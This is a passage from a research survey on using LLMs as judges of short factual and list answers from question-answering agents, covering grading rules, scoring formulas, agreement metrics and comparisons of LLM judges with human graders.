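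A candidate answer can be more detailed than the gold answer, as when the gold answer is "1960" and the candidate is "July 4, 1960". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts a candidate as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the gold answer. The full date implies the year, so it passes. If the two answers were swapped, the candidate should fail, as it would under the definition behind BEM. *FrugalRAG* also accepts a more precise answer, provided the extra details are correct. But the judge can't check the day and month against "1960", so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

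*Cortex* (2026) grades an incomplete answer as incorrect and an answer too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. It isn't obvious which grade "the 1960s" should get when the question asks for a year.

Wei and colleagues avoided many such cases by writing questions that ask "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when". Still, seven of the 1,000 answers in their check were wrong because they were incomplete, for example giving only a year when the question asked for the month and year.

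Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed storing gold answers at several levels of detail. For Barack Obama's date of birth, these could be "August 4, 1961", "August 1961" and "1961". A candidate is accurate if it matches any of them, and more informative if it matches a more specific one. "1961" then counts as correct but less informative, and a system gains nothing by inventing a day. Someone, or a program, must first add the coarser answers to the benchmark.

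Wei and colleagues require a numerical answer to match the gold answer to its last significant figure. If the gold answer for a paper's citation count is 120k, "115k" and "124k" are correct because both round to 120k, while "113k" is incorrect. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the gold answer.

One example in the prompt contradicts this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. The example is meant to show that the unit can be left out.

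The rule is also very strict when the gold answer is a long exact number. SimpleQA gives 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532, which is only 46 lower. Haas and colleagues therefore wrote an acceptable range into the gold answer of each numeric question. Of the 201 numeric answers they classified, 89 still had to match exactly (mostly small counts), 84 got a margin of about 1%, and 12 got a margin of about 5%. They excluded the other 16. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

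Ordinary code can compare numerical answers once the judge has extracted them. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, has the judge copy out the number from the response, and code then accepts a difference of up to 0.5. This uses the language model only for reading free text, which string matching does badly. *MoNaCo* (2025), a benchmark of questions that draw on dozens of documents, has the judge do both steps. Its prompt allows a margin of "1 to 5.5 percentage points", so the judge also has to decide where in that range the limit lies.

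Differences in date format seriously affect string metrics, but a judge can usually handle them easily. SimpleQA gives "November 28th, 1968" as the date when a Colombian municipality was created. If a system answers "1968-11-28", the usual clean-up turns this into "19681128", which shares no word with the gold answer, so token F1 is 0. A judge should accept the answer, since only the meaning matters under SimpleQA's rules. "03/04/1968" is harder because it means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues have a rule for such ambiguous dates.

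**Competing answers.** A system can improve its chances by naming several candidates. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The gold answer is Wout Weghorst, and the original grading prompt treats "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect. It also treats a series of alternatives ("either … or it could be …") as incorrect. Haas and colleagues changed the prompt so that a response may mention several candidates if it finally commits to one, which the judge then grades. A response that never commits counts as not attempted.

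*FrugalRAG* is more lenient. A response that lists several items passes if one matches the gold answer, unless the question asks for a single item and the others are wrong. *TRAPSBench* is even more lenient when a model declares a question unanswerable but mentions the right answer in its reasoning. The judge extracts that answer anyway.

Many refusals are less direct than "I don't know" and harder to recognise. One question in Haas and colleagues' sample asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in a certain department. The gold answer is 7, but the response was "a very long time", with a note that the series doesn't give an exact number. This can be read as a refusal or as a false claim about the series. Haas and colleagues treat such responses as not attempted and added more examples of them to the prompt. Chen and colleagues' prompt allows only two grades,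 correct and incorrect, so any refusal must be graded incorrect.

Grading rules differ on whether a correct answer with a wrong detail should pass. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, one model gave the gold answer, Sri Prakasa, and added when he took office and when he left. Suppose it had given the wrong year for his departure. Haas and colleagues tell the judge to ignore anything beyond the direct answer that doesn't contradict the gold answer, so the response would pass. The rules in *Cortex* count an answer that "adds a false claim" as incorrect, so the response would fail if the judge detected the error. The gold answer contains no dates, so the judge would have to supply the right year itself.

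Both policies are defensible. The first suits a researcher who wants to know whether an agent found the requested fact, and the second suits one who cares whether users can trust the whole response. Two studies that report "accuracy as judged by an LLM" may therefore have measured different things, and readers can tell only if both studies publish their grading prompts.

### Answers that are lists

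Lists are hard to grade because an answer can be partly right. Among the answer types that Ho and colleagues examined, people and the judge agreed least about occupations, with a correlation of 0.35 between their verdicts, compared with at least 0.77 for every other type. In one case, the gold answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the system answered "hip hop artist". In another, the gold answer was "actor", and the system added four more occupations. The human grader rejected both answers and the judge accepted both. The prompt had no rule for missing or extra items.

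Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, grade lists one element at a time. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions, each with a gold list of 3 to 10 elements. They found that a judge that sees two whole lists tends to accept the candidate if most of it looks plausible, and so overlooks individual inventions and omissions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program splits both lists into their elements.
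2. It measures the word overlap between every candidate element and every gold element, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap.
3. The judge marks each pair correct or incorrect. Candidate elements without a partner are automatically incorrect.
4. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 from the elements marked correct.

One question asks for the Bruno Mars songs that received a certain award nomination and that he both performed and choreographed. The gold list is "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". Suppose a model answers "Treasure", "The Lazy Song", "Grenade" and "Uptown Funk". The first two match songs on the gold list despite the different order. One of the other two is paired with "Finesse (Remix)", and the judge rejects the match. The last has no gold song left to be paired with. Two of the model's four songs are correct, so precision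 is 2/4, and they cover two of the three gold songs, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. The formula is the same as for token F1, with list elements in place of words.

Pairing the elements first also saves money. Two lists of ten elements take ten calls to the judge, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 100. Word overlap is a crude measure, but here it only has to find each element's most likely partner, and it did so correctly 99.7% of the time. On 571 lists that people also graded, the correlation between the automatic and human F1 scores was 0.965.

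The method requires a properly formatted list, so the score partly measures whether a model follows formatting instructions. For questions where order matters, such as the first eight presidents of the US Senate, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair the elements by position instead.

### Two grades, three grades or a scale

Most judges of multi-hop agents use two grades. With a third grade, researchers can distinguish a system that gives made-up answers from one that declines to answer, but they need a way to combine the grades into one score.

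Wei and colleagues use an F-score. Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, *c*/(*c* + *i* + *n*), and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, *c*/(*c* + *i*). This simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

An incorrect answer adds twice as much to the F-score's denominator as a refusal, so it lowers the score more. A model can still gain from guessing. Replacing a refusal with a guess adds 1 to the denominator whether the guess is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. A guess with probability *q* of being right therefore raises the expected score if 2*q* is greater than the F-score, *F*. A model with an F-score of 40% gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure, which is a lower threshold than the 50% Wei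 and colleagues give. They suggest an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and a penalty for a wrong answer.

The choice can change which model scores higher. The percentages below are Haas and colleagues' results for two models from 2025. The last row includes a one-point penalty.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.2 | 27.8 |
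| Incorrect | 16.3 | 69.1 |
| Not attempted | 64.5 | 3.1 |
| F-score | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 2.9 | −41.3 |

Gemini has a much higher share of correct answers than Claude, their F-scores are almost equal, and Claude scores far higher when wrong answers are penalised. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same benchmark but reports only the share of correct answers, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. It also tells the models that wrong answers are not penalised and that they should guess. Its figures therefore cannot be compared with the F-scores from Haas and colleagues, although both use the same grading prompt.

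For a three-way score, the grader must also separate wrong answers from refusals. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark of the same kind, reports that the original SimpleQA grader too often marked wrong answers as not attempted. After the KoSimpleQA team added three kinds of counter-example to the prompt, the grader's agreement with human experts on this distinction rose from 75.3% to 97.6% on one model's responses.

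Some graders award partial credit. Inspect has an option for answers that come close, which are worth 0.5 by default. *MoNaCo* has a continuous score for numbers. With a gold answer *g* and a candidate *x*, it is

$$1 - \frac{|g - x|}{\max(|g|, |x|)}$$

For example, one answer that the SimpleQA grader had trouble grading was to a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The gold answer is 200, and the response is 180. The *MoNaCo* score would be 1 − 20/200 = 0.9, even though 180 is outside the margin for a "yes". Partial credit keeps information that a yes or no discards, but the average is harder to interpret. If nearly correct answers get half marks, a score of 60% could mean 60 fully correct answers out of 100, or 20 fully correct and 80 nearly correct ones.

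### Calling the judge only when exact match fails

In the two-stage design that Ho and colleagues recommend, the judge grades only the answers that fail exact match. They scored eight models this way and also by sending every answer to the judge. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, the two scores differ by no more than half a percentage point in 15 of the 16 comparisons on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the other, Mixtral 8x7B on HotpotQA scored 84.6% with the two-stage design and 87.0% when the judge graded everything. Skipping the judge for exact matches can't explain that gap, because every exact match passes and so skipping can only raise a score. Either some of the judge's verdicts on the other answers must have differed between the two runs, or the runs must have differed in some other way.

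The saving depends on how often the system's answers match exactly. At Feng and colleagues' price of $0.0008 per verdict, judging all 7,405 HotpotQA development questions would cost about $5.90. The two-stage design would cut that to about $2.60 for Gemma 2 9B, which has an exact match rate of 56.4%, but only to about $5.50 for Mixtral, which has a rate of 7.1%. The design therefore saves least on systems that give wordy answers, which are the ones that most need a judge.

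## How closely do LLM judges agree with human graders?

Researchers test an LLM judge by having people grade some of the same answers and comparing the verdicts. The results vary widely, from tests where the judge and the people disagree on only one answer in a hundred to tests where the judge does worse than simple string matching.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose a person and an LLM judge grade the same 100 answers, and the person is always right.

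| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person: wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here (75 + 15)/100 = 90%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would still reach 80%, because 80 of the answers are correct.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *p*ₑ:

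$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the two graders would agree if they gave verdicts at random, each keeping their own rate of "correct" verdicts, which is 80% for both here. They would agree on "correct" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and on "wrong" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The judge that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0.

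Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is 75/80 = 94% in this example. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which is 15/20 = 75%. The judge therefore accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, which a reader couldn't tell from the 90% agreement or the kappa of 0.69.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the judge gives a system the right score. In the table, the five false acceptances cancel the five false rejections, so the judge's score for the system is 80%, the same as its true accuracy. If all ten errors had been false rejections, agreement would still be 90% and kappa would rise to 0.74, but the judge's score would be 70%, ten points too low.

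Some studies use other measures. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prefer Scott's pi, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled verdicts. They prefer it because kappa lowers a judge's score less than pi does when the judge accepts too many or too few answers. Ho and colleagues use Pearson's correlation. For yes/no verdicts, all three measures are equal if the judge and the person accept the same number of answers. Otherwise the correlation is the highest and pi the lowest. In the example with ten false rejections, the correlation is 0.76, kappa is 0.737 and pi is 0.733.

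### GPT-4 on short factual answers

The evidence on GPT-4 itself is mixed. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had it grade answers to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The answers came from several language models, each given ten snippets from a single Wikipedia search. HotpotQA's questions are multi-hop, but the models didn't search step by step as an agent would.

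The researchers worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's annotators graded 688 answers from Natural Questions, 316 from TriviaQA and 784 from HotpotQA. GPT-4 and three smaller models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R) then judged the same answers. The table gives each automated grader's kappa with the human verdicts.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
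|---|---|---|---|
| Containment match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

GPT-4 agreed with human graders much more than containment match did on HotpotQA, but slightly less on Natural Questions. The second difference could be due to chance, since sampling error on 688 answers can shift a kappa of this size by about 0.06 in either direction. GPT-4 also agreed with human graders less than the smaller models did on Natural Questions, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

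GPT-4 was the most capable model but, oddly, the weakest LLM judge on a task that Verga and colleagues describe as "essentially a fuzzy string matching exercise". They suggest that GPT-4 reasoned too much, using background knowledge to decide whether an answer was true instead of just comparing it with the gold answer. To investigate, they varied GPT-4's prompt on Natural Questions.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Kappa |
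|---|---|
| Instruction without graded examples | 0.518 |
| Examples laid out as turns of a chat | 0.561 |
| Examples without the instruction | 0.594 |
| Standard prompt (instruction and examples) | 0.627 |
| Standard prompt, instruction in a separate system message | 0.637 |
| New instruction not to overthink | 0.725 |

The new instruction told GPT-4 not to worry about real-world facts and described the task as soft matching. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the instruction also changed the definition of a correct answer. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4 judged whether an answer was correct compared with the gold answer. Under the new one, an answer could count as correct if it contained the meaning of the gold answer. Cohere had given its annotators almost exactly that criterion, so GPT-4 may have improved simply because its instructions were now closer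 to theirs.

The prompt that worked best for GPT-4 lowered GPT-3.5's kappa from about 0.73 to 0.51 and Command R's from 0.734 to 0.687, while Claude 3 Haiku's hardly changed. Verga and colleagues devised the prompt after seeing GPT-4's weak results on Natural Questions, so GPT-4's kappa of 0.725 may be slightly too high.

GPT-4 did better in a study by Thakur and colleagues, which had nine language models answer 400 TriviaQA questions. GPT-4 Turbo's grades agreed with those of human graders at a Scott's pi of 0.87, compared with 0.64 for containment match and 0.47 for exact match. Its agreement with the human graders changed little across four prompts, which ranged from a bare request for a verdict to detailed guidelines with examples.

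The choice of dataset probably explains part of this contrast. TriviaQA lists many aliases for each answer, and its quiz questions usually have one clear answer. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into a search engine. Many of these are ambiguous, so the judge's standard for a correct answer matters more.

### Lenient judges

Thakur and colleagues compared eleven LLM judges in total and concluded that they tend to accept an answer when in doubt. They reached this conclusion with a simple model of how a judge makes errors. Suppose the judge applies the human graders' criteria with probability *P*c. The rest of the time, it ignores the answer and says "correct" with probability *P*₊. Both probabilities follow from the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

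$$P_c = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1, \qquad P_+ = \frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{1 - P_c}$$

*P*₊ is the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, so it is above 0.5 when a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. This was true of ten of the eleven judges. *P*₊ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for the older Llama 2 70B.

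Working backwards from the published values gives approximate error rates, which are easier to interpret.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 99% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | over 99% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 96% | 74% |

The judges differ mainly in how many wrong answers they accept. All five accept nearly every correct answer, but Llama 2 70B also accepts about a third of the wrong ones.

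A lenient judge in this sense doesn't necessarily give scores that are too high. The judge in the 100-answer example has a *P*₊ of 0.8, but its errors cancel out exactly. Most of the answers are correct, so a low rate of false rejections produces as many errors as a high rate of false acceptances. GPT-4 Turbo gave seven of the nine systems lower scores than people did.

Many of the false acceptances involved answers that were only partly right. Thakur and colleagues manually classified the errors in 900 answers from Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague or incomplete. Human graders were instructed to mark such answers wrong, such as "December" when the gold answer was "December 20".

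A judge with a high pi can still score a system's accuracy too high or too low. Thakur and colleagues report that the best judges' scores differ from human scores by up to 5 points. Their table shows a larger difference for Llama 2 13B Chat, which scored 64.75% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 56.5% with human graders.

A grader with a low pi can still rank systems well. Containment match scored every system 10 to 22 points too low, but consistently enough to put them in almost the same order as the human graders did. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking (1 means the rankings are identical), compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B. A researcher who only wants to know which of these nine systems is best would gain nothing from the more expensive graders.

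### One judge, different systems

A judge may agree with people on one system's answers but not on another's. The clearest example comes from EVOUNA, a collection of human-graded answers that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge because they didn't have enough access to GPT-4. Here are its results on Natural Questions and the agreement between two people on a sample of the same answers. All figures are percentages.

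| System that answered | Judge's agreement with people | Judge's sensitivity | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (short answers) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 69.5 | 64.8 | 95.5 |

FiD returned a few words, while Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, wrote long replies with background information. The judge rejected about 35% of Bing Chat's correct answers. These figures and the systems' scores imply a kappa of about 0.85 on FiD's answers but only 0.36 on Bing Chat's. Containment match did better than the judge on Bing Chat's answers, with 82.3% agreement and a kappa of about 0.57.

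Such uneven agreement distorts comparisons between systems. Human graders gave Bing Chat about 79%, the second-highest score of the five systems, but the GPT-3.5 judge gave it 54.1%, the lowest. The judge's sensitivity across all five systems combined would not have revealed this problem.

The same table also shows that two people agreed on Bing Chat's replies almost as often as on FiD's short ones, so the difficulty lay with the LLM judge rather than the answers.

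Later models seem to handle longer answers much better. In a second experiment, Verga and colleagues used six language models as agents, which answered the Bamboogle questions with an internet search tool and a set of HotpotQA questions with a Wikipedia search tool. People graded 750 Bamboogle answers and 595 HotpotQA answers. The kappas below pool all six agents.

| Grader | Bamboogle | HotpotQA |
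|---|---|---|
| Containment match | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Command R | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.898 | 0.849 |
| Panel of all three | 0.896 | 0.871 |

This is more relevant to multi-hop agents than the single-search experiment is, but GPT-4 wasn't one of the judges. GPT-4's 0.830 on HotpotQA therefore doesn't directly measure how well it would grade an agent.

All three LLM judges agreed with human graders more closely than containment match did on both benchmarks. Containment match's agreement also varied more across agents. On Bamboogle, its kappa was 0.849 for answers from GPT-3.5 but only 0.599 for answers from Cohere's Command R. Date formats may be one reason. Verga and colleagues noticed that string matching penalised Cohere's models for writing dates in the British or Canadian way when the gold answers used the American format.

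Ho and colleagues also found that agreement varied with the system being graded. Qwen 2.5 72B's grades had an average correlation of 0.85 with people's, but the correlation ranged from 0.72 for Mixtral 8x7B's answers to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B's. Each figure is based on 161 answers, so part of the spread is noise. Two other judges had lower average correlations, with 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for Mistral 7B.

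Even Mistral 7B did better than token F1, whose average correlation was at most 0.45 at the six cutoffs Ho and colleagues tried. Their judges also improved with simpler prompts. Qwen's average rose to 0.88 without any graded examples and to 0.91 when the prompt left out the source passage. But GPT-4 did much worse without examples in Verga and colleagues' experiment, so simpler prompts don't always help.

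### Several judges voting

If three judges each grade 90% of answers correctly and make their errors independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. Real judges tend to misgrade the same answers, so the gain is smaller.

Verga and colleagues propose a panel in which GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R vote. In the single-search experiment, the panel had the highest kappa on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but beat the best single judge by only 0.014 and 0.004, respectively. It came second to Haiku on HotpotQA, and one of its members did slightly better than the panel on each of the two agent benchmarks. The panel's main advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance which member will be best. Haiku was the best single judge on three of the five sets of answers, and Command R on the other two.

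The panel also gave more accurate scores. Verga and colleagues compared each grader's accuracy figure for each agent with the human figure. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel, the lowest of any grader, and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest. At 2024 prices, running all three panel members cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

Cohere had a commercial interest in these results. Its model Command R was one of the judges on the panel, Cohere supplied some of the answers, and its staff did the human grading. But GPT-4's weak result on Natural Questions doesn't depend on Command R, since GPT-3.5 and Haiku also agreed with the human graders more than GPT-4 did. The graders also weren't told which model wrote each answer.

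*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) tested a similar panel of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The same three models also produced the answers, each responding to 100 questions from TriviaQA, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three graduate students graded every answer, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The ranges below cover the three answering models and, for single judges, the three judges as well.

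| Benchmark | Kappa of single judges | Kappa of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.71 to 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.79 |

Majority voting among the three judges usually improved agreement with human graders, especially on HotpotQA, but it could also reduce it. On Llama 3.1 70B's answers to TriviaQA questions, Mistral 7B alone had a kappa of 0.86, while the majority vote had 0.79 because the other two judges outvoted Mistral 7B.

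### Judges after GPT-4

By 2025, GPT-4 was no longer among the best judges. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, compared 54 models. Each model judged 1,994 answers from six sources, including 342 from HotpotQA. The other five sources covered single-passage questions, conversations, technical support and company documents.

Three trained annotators scored every answer 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it failed to. Each LLM judge scored every answer twice on a similar scale, with the order of the gold answer and the candidate answer swapped the second time. The two scores were averaged to reduce any effect of the order.

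Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with the average human score, at 0.880. GPT-4 came 32nd, at 0.811. But correlation can be high even if a judge always scores too low, so Han and colleagues also calculated each judge's kappa with each of the three annotators and averaged the three kappas.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 |
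| Llama 3 70B | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.809 | 0.720 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.793 | 0.703 |

A newer or more capable model isn't always a better judge. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both from 2024, did better than the chat version of GPT-5. Very small models did badly, though, and Llama 3.2 1B had a kappa of almost zero.

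The human annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and a few LLM judges agreed with the annotators more closely than that. Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may be more reliable than a single person, or that they may ignore subtleties over which people reasonably disagree.

A judge can agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose half the answers are correct and three people independently grade all the answers with 95% accuracy. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of the answers, for a kappa of 0.81. A perfect judge would agree with each person on 95% of the answers, for a kappa of 0.90. Fewer mistakes may not explain the NVIDIA result, though, because some of the disagreement there may have been about how much partial credit to give.

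In a 2026 validation on 200 examples, GPT-4.1 mini reached a kappa of 0.840 with human labels, compared with 0.703 in Han and colleagues' comparison. If about half of the 200 answers were correct, the margin of error on the 0.840 is roughly 0.08, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Why the figures differ between studies

GPT-4.1 mini's results differed between those two tests because the answers and the human grading were different, not because it became a better judge. Such differences affect every comparison between the studies above.

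Kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge in the 100-answer example has a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 75% and a kappa of 0.69. If 95% of the answers were correct instead of 80%, its agreement with people would rise to 93%, but its kappa would fall to 0.48.

In Badshah and Sajjad's HotpotQA results, the judges' majority vote had a kappa of 0.96 on GPT-3.5's answers, 0.94 on Mistral 7B's and 0.88 on Llama 3.1 70B's. Given the published accuracy figures, each kappa corresponds to exactly one disagreement in 100 answers. The kappas differ only because people marked 16 of GPT-3.5's answers wrong, 9 of Mistral's and 4 of Llama's. With so few wrong answers, the test is also weak evidence of how many wrong answers the majority vote would accept on a harder benchmark.

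**The graders' instructions.** Instructions for human graders, like prompts for LLM judges, differ on whether a correct answer with a wrong extra detail should pass. Such an answer should fail under Thakur and colleagues' guidelines. It should pass under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, which tell graders to ignore any explanation after the direct answer. It should also pass under Verga and colleagues' guidelines, because it contains the gold answer.

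Verga and colleagues' rule can be very lenient. In one graded example from their prompt for multi-hop answers, the question is about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. The reply gives 3,767 square kilometres, then mentions another source that puts it at 310. The gold answer is 310, and the example labels the reply correct. A judge using the SimpleQA prompt would probably reject this reply for offering alternatives, and so would disagree with Cohere's annotators on such answers even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

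Human graders sometimes disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Badshah and Sajjad measured agreement among their three graders with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 on HotpotQA but only between 0.74 and 0.81 on TruthfulQA. The LLM judges' lower agreement with humans on TruthfulQA is therefore partly because its answers are harder for anyone to grade.

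Thakur and colleagues deliberately chose a task on which people agree. On 1,200 answers, their three graders had an average Scott's pi of 0.96 with the majority verdict. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.87 is clearly lower, but it would have been well above the human level of agreement in Han and colleagues' data.

Human graders can agree at different rates on questions from the same source. Two of Wang and colleagues' graders disagreed on about 3% to 5% of answers to Natural Questions, compared with 13.6% in Kamalloo and colleagues' study of NQ-Open. Unlike Kamalloo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time and had their graders follow the gold answer even if it was factually wrong.

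**The choice of questions.** Removing difficult cases makes judges look better. Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions for human grading and discarded 39 because the gold answer was wrong. Qwen's average correlation of 0.85 with human grades applies to the other 161. It would probably be lower on all 200 if people graded by the facts rather than the gold answer, because a judge that follows a wrong gold answer marks the true answer as incorrect.

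## Which errors do LLM judges make systematically?

Some of a judge's errors depend on the judge model's knowledge, the model that wrote the answer or the answer's wording, so they can favour one agent over another.

### When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the gold answer

A judge should compare the candidate answer with the gold answer even if it would have answered the question differently. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this by replacing gold answers with wrong ones. For a question asking who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, it replaces "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell", the name of an American actor. If the candidate also says Bing Russell, a judge that follows its instructions marks it correct.

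The questions came from four datasets, with about 1,000 each from NQ-Open, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), and about 450 from FreshQA, which labels its questions by how quickly the answer changes. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers, one sentence giving the original answer and another giving the replacement. Pairing each candidate with each of the two gold answers makes four pairings. The right verdict is "correct" only when the candidate matches the gold answer. This is true of half the pairings, so a judge that always gives the same verdict is right 50% of the time.

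There were two main kinds of replacement. A random swap uses the answer to another question in the same dataset, matched by type, so a date replaces a date. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made of.

Thirteen models judged the pairings using the SimpleQA grading prompt. With the original gold answers, every judge in the table below gave the right verdict at least 92% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost after random swaps of the gold answers.

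| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
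| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5 only fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps caused smaller drops, with GPT-4o losing 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8 and 13 on the other datasets, and GPT-5 never losing more than 1.3.

The four pairings show that judges fail in different ways. These are the percentages of right verdicts on NQ-Open with random swaps.

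| Gold answer | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B, reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | correct | 94.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| original | replacement | wrong | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| replacement | original | wrong | 91.7 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 92.6 |
| replacement | replacement | correct | 26.8 | 54.3 | 96.2 | 98.7 |

Most of GPT-4o's errors were false rejections. It rejected nearly three quarters of the candidates that matched the replaced gold answer. On SciQ it accepted 14.0% of the candidates that matched and 14.5% of those that didn't, so its verdicts there gave no indication of whether a candidate matched.

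The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B mostly made false acceptances. It passed almost every candidate that matched the replacement gold answer, but on SciQ it also passed 76% of the candidates that gave the original answer, which contradicted the replacement. False acceptances like these raise reported accuracy, whereas false rejections lower it.

### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

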